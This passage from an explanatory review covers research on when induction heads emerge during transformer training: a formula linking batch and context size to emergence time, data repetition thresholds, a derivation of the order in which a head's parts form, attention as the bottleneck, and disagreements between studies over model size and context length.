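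The settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds show how far the formula can be off:

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Observed updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

With 16 sequences per batch, lengthening the context from 64 to 256 tokens cut the number of updates to a third, and going from 256 to 1,024 roughly halved it. The last doubling reduced it by only about 11%, while the formula predicts 35%. The benefit of longer contexts seems to run out.

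Model size made no measurable difference, so Aoyama and colleagues left it out of the formula. However, their 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase in model size runs from 26% fewer to 33% more updates.

### How much repetition the data needs

Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether the heads form at all, using two measures of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these, A and E, are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

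The researchers generated training sequences from the word-pair statistics of web text, set the two measures to chosen values and trained 60 models. Induction heads formed when reliability was above a boundary of roughly

$$\text{reliability}=0.156\times\text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

Reliability mattered more than frequency. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not when the two values were swapped, even though the number of repeated pairs was the same. In another experiment, with fully artificial languages, vocabulary properties mattered only near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only if word frequencies followed Zipf's law and the words fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

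The boundary does not apply directly to ordinary text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token sequences have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on these sequences formed induction heads. Repetition in real text may be concentrated in certain words and passages, whereas the artificial sequences had the same repetition rates for every token. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how realistic uniform rates are.

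### The order in which training builds the parts

The formula gives a time but doesn't explain it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived the formation of an induction head from gradient descent in a simplified two-layer transformer. The model reads $N$ item-label pairs and then has to give the label for one of the items. They proved that 19 numbers are enough to describe the weights throughout training, however large the model is. In their experiments, three of these numbers produced the induction head, and it formed just as well when the other 16 stayed at zero.

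When all three start at zero, the parts of the head emerge from the output backwards:

1. **Copying to the output.** Untrained attention is spread evenly, so it retrieves an average of the whole context. This average contains a little of the correct label, in proportion to $1/N$. The model learns to output it after a time proportional to $N$.
2. **Matching in the second layer.** Evenly spread attention in the first layer also leaves a faint trace of each item at the position of its label. The gradient for matching the final item to these traces is proportional to $1/N^2$, so this step takes a time proportional to $N^2$.
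3. **Attending to the preceding item in the first layer.** Once the other two parts are in place, this part gets a strong gradient and soon follows.

The total time grows as $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the head take about four times as long to form. The exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured, but could not derive, in ordinary transformers on a similar recall task. The proof of these times assumes very small training steps on the whole data distribution, perpendicular inputs, and a question that always concerns the last pair.

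An experiment in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fits the first step of this order. Before the sudden drop in loss, a small transformer chose at random between the two labels in its prompt. It had learned to output labels from the prompt, but not to select the right one. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as the induction heads formed.

### Attention as the bottleneck

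If the output weights are partly ready before attention is, giving a model the right attention pattern should end the plateau. Gopalani and Hu tested this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* with a one-layer transformer that learned to add neighboring numbers in a list. The share of attention on the relevant positions began to rise while the loss was still almost flat. Multiplying the attention on those positions by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it.

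They also started new training runs with some of the weights from a finished run. The plateau disappeared when they reused the weights that determine attention, but not when they reused the final feed-forward layer or the embeddings. They do not explain why attention is slow to learn.

Baherwani and colleagues applied a similar test to the Pythia models they had used to study string copying. String copying had emerged at different training steps depending on the seed, and earlier on average in larger models. They found the same pattern when the models had to complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list or identify which of two people receives something.

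For each task, Baherwani and colleagues took the first model checkpoint that gave the right answer and the checkpoint just before it. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, but replaced the attention maps of selected heads with those from the later one. Replacing the maps of 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, which are the two attention patterns of an induction head.

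The earlier copies therefore already had most of the other components they needed. The transplant may still overstate the role of attention. A head computes its attention map from the output of earlier layers, so the later map can include improvements from other parts of the network. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by how much each one helped on the prompt being tested.

Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on two artificial tasks to study what makes attention patterns hard to learn. In one task, each output bit was the parity of $s$ out of $S$ input bits. With 8 input bits, the models learned the task for any $s$. With 16, they had the most trouble when $s$ was about 8. With 32, they learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless $s$ was 1 or 32.

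Directing attention to the right bits made the task easy. With 8 relevant bits out of 16, the loss converged in under 1,000 steps, whereas without help it barely improved in 10,000. However, the right attention pattern is the hidden subset itself, and finding that subset is the hard part of sparse parity, so the intervention supplied most of the answer. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions through learned weights instead of attention, provides better evidence that attention adds to the difficulty. It learned the task about ten times faster than the transformer.

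The other task used cellular automata, in which each cell's next value depends on three neighboring cells in the previous state. The model had to infer from the sequence which of 256 rules applied. Baherwani and colleagues lengthened the states while keeping the number of tokens per batch constant. Plateaus grew longer, and with 512 cells the models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they directed attention to the right cells, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps regardless of state length. In both artificial tasks, the relevant tokens are always at the same positions. An induction head has to find them by content, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that content-based attention patterns may behave differently.

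### The disagreement about model size

Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size, while Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learn earlier. Both groups used Pythia models, so model family is not the obvious explanation. The studies differ mainly in what they measured. Aoyama and colleagues recorded when the best head began to attend to the right token. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the correct token became the model's top prediction, which also requires the head's contribution to outweigh all other influences on the prediction.

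The task closest to pure induction was completing "atten-" with "tion" after an earlier occurrence of the word, and even small models learned this early. Copying a whole string was harder. Baherwani and colleagues also trained new 160-million-parameter models on different text for 5,000 steps. The models learned to complete the repeated word, but none learned to copy the string.

This could also explain why the two groups found such different amounts of randomness. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the standard deviation of emergence time across seeds was only about 2% to 16%. The first appearance of an induction head may be quite predictable, while the abilities that build on it depend more on the seed.

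Some disagreement remains, because Baherwani and colleagues report that larger models were faster on average in all their tasks, including word completion. But Aoyama and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect of size in the Pythia models. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the formula puts the transition at about 390 updates. The nearest saved copies are from steps 256 and 512, so the transition could occur at considerably different steps in models of different sizes and still fall between the same two copies.

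Researchers could settle the disagreement by training models of several sizes, with at least ten seeds each, and saving a copy about every 20 updates during the transition. They would then test every copy on attention to repeated random tokens, word completion and string copying. If attention improved at the same time in all sizes but copying came earlier in larger models, each group would be right about a different ability. If attention also improved earlier in larger models, the formula would need a term for model size.

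### The disagreement about context length

In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments on natural text, induction heads formed after fewer updates when the context was longer. In the artificial tasks, and in Muşat and colleagues' derivation, a longer context delayed learning. Part of this conflict comes from counting updates, because an update with longer sequences contains more tokens. According to the formula, doubling the context reduces the updates needed by 35% but increases the tokens needed by 30%.

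The number of tokens per update explains only part of the effect of context length. Doubling the batch size also doubles the tokens per update, but it reduces the number of updates by only 23%. For 4,096 tokens per update, the formula predicts 6,600 updates with 16 sequences of 256 tokens and 4,700 with 4 sequences of 1,024, so the longer context needs 29% fewer updates. In the cellular automata, by contrast, a longer context was a disadvantage at a constant number of tokens. The size of the advantage is uncertain. When Aoyama and colleagues refitted the formula to the six settings with three seeds, the exponents changed to 0.47 and 0.59, which would reduce the advantage to about 15%.

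Repetition may explain the rest. In the web text, lengthening sequences from 64 to 1,024 tokens raises the average frequency from 0.17 to 0.46 and the average reliability from 0.07 to 0.14. A longer text contains more irrelevant tokens but also more patterns that an induction head can complete, whereas a longer list in a recall task without repetition adds only irrelevant pairs.

This fits Zucchet and colleagues' simplified model, in which the plateau is proportional to the sequence length divided by the number of times the relevant token appears, so the plateau stays the same if both grow at the same rate. Muşat and colleagues similarly suggest that the bursty sequences in Chan and colleagues' experiments may work by shortening the effective context.

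The training objective could also matter. In Muşat and colleagues' task, the model is scored only on the final answer, after it has read the whole list. A language model is scored on every token, so even with a long context, some of its training is on the short contexts at the beginning of each sequence.

The direct evidence on repetition is mixed. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of sequences with repeated word pairs while keeping the batch and context sizes constant. More repetition made the heads' scores rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. The correlation between repetition and the start of the rise was −0.64, which is in the expected direction, but it came from only a few settings.

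Longer contexts may eventually delay induction heads in natural text too. In runs with 128 sequences per batch and up to 4,096 tokens per sequence, Aoyama and colleagues saw signs that the heads formed later at large context lengths. They suggest that the benefits of more tokens and more repetition eventually level off, while finding the right token keeps getting harder. They stress that this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, their formula applies only up to a certain context length.

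One could separate these effects by training models on three versions of the same text, with the same number of tokens per update:

- short passages of 64 tokens,
- continuous passages of 1,024 tokens,
- sequences of 1,024 tokens made by joining 16 unrelated short passages.

The joined sequences would be as long as the continuous ones but would contain fewer repeated names and phrases. Common words would still recur, so researchers would have to measure frequency and reliability in all three versions. They would also have to test every model on repeated sequences of the same length.

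If heads formed latest with the joined sequences and earliest with the continuous ones, length itself would delay their formation, but repetition in natural text would more than offset that delay. If the joined and continuous sequences gave the same result, the additional repetition could not explain why longer contexts help.
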